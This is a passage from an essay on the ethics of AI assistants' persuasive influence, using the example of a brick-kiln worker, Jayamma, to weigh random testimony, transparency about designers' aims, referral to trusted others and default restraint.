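An assistant can give such testimony to a user directly, as long as it doesn't choose the stories for their effect. Jayamma could hear from a woman who asked her husband for part of his wages and was glad she did, and from another whose husband beat her for asking. If the assistant drew the stories at random from a large collection, it couldn't pick the ones most likely to convince her, though whoever compiled the collection still could.

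The assistant could also be open about what it is doing. Before asking whether the arrangement with her husband is fair, it might tell her that it asks because the people who designed it think unequal arrangements often harm women. She would then know whose opinion prompted the question and could decide how much it mattered to her. But openness may not make the assistant any less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found that policy messages were no less persuasive when labelled as the work of an AI. Telling her about the assistant's aims is mainly a matter of respect, and she would need some other protection against its persuasive skill.

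Other people are the obvious protection against an adviser's influence. Lang expects many advisers to send their users out to talk to others and try things, and he thinks isolated or impressionable people are the most at risk. But the people Jayamma can most easily talk to include her husband and the kiln's foreman, who both benefit from her acceptance. Her neighbours may enforce the norms that lowered her expectations. A women's organization like SEWA, or women at the kiln that pays equally, would be more useful. The assistant could suggest several such people and let her choose.

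Lang also proposes that an adviser should restrain its influence by default, keeping to text and stating facts as neutrally as it can unless the user asks for something livelier. That would protect people from some manipulation, but it would also exclude anything like Lila Datania's videos. A neutral paragraph saying that training was available might have had no effect on her viewers. An assistant could stay plain where the outcome depends on what a woman values, as with Jayamma's marriage, and be more vivid where she has underestimated what she can do. In the second case, she can find out whether the assistant is right by going to the first class.
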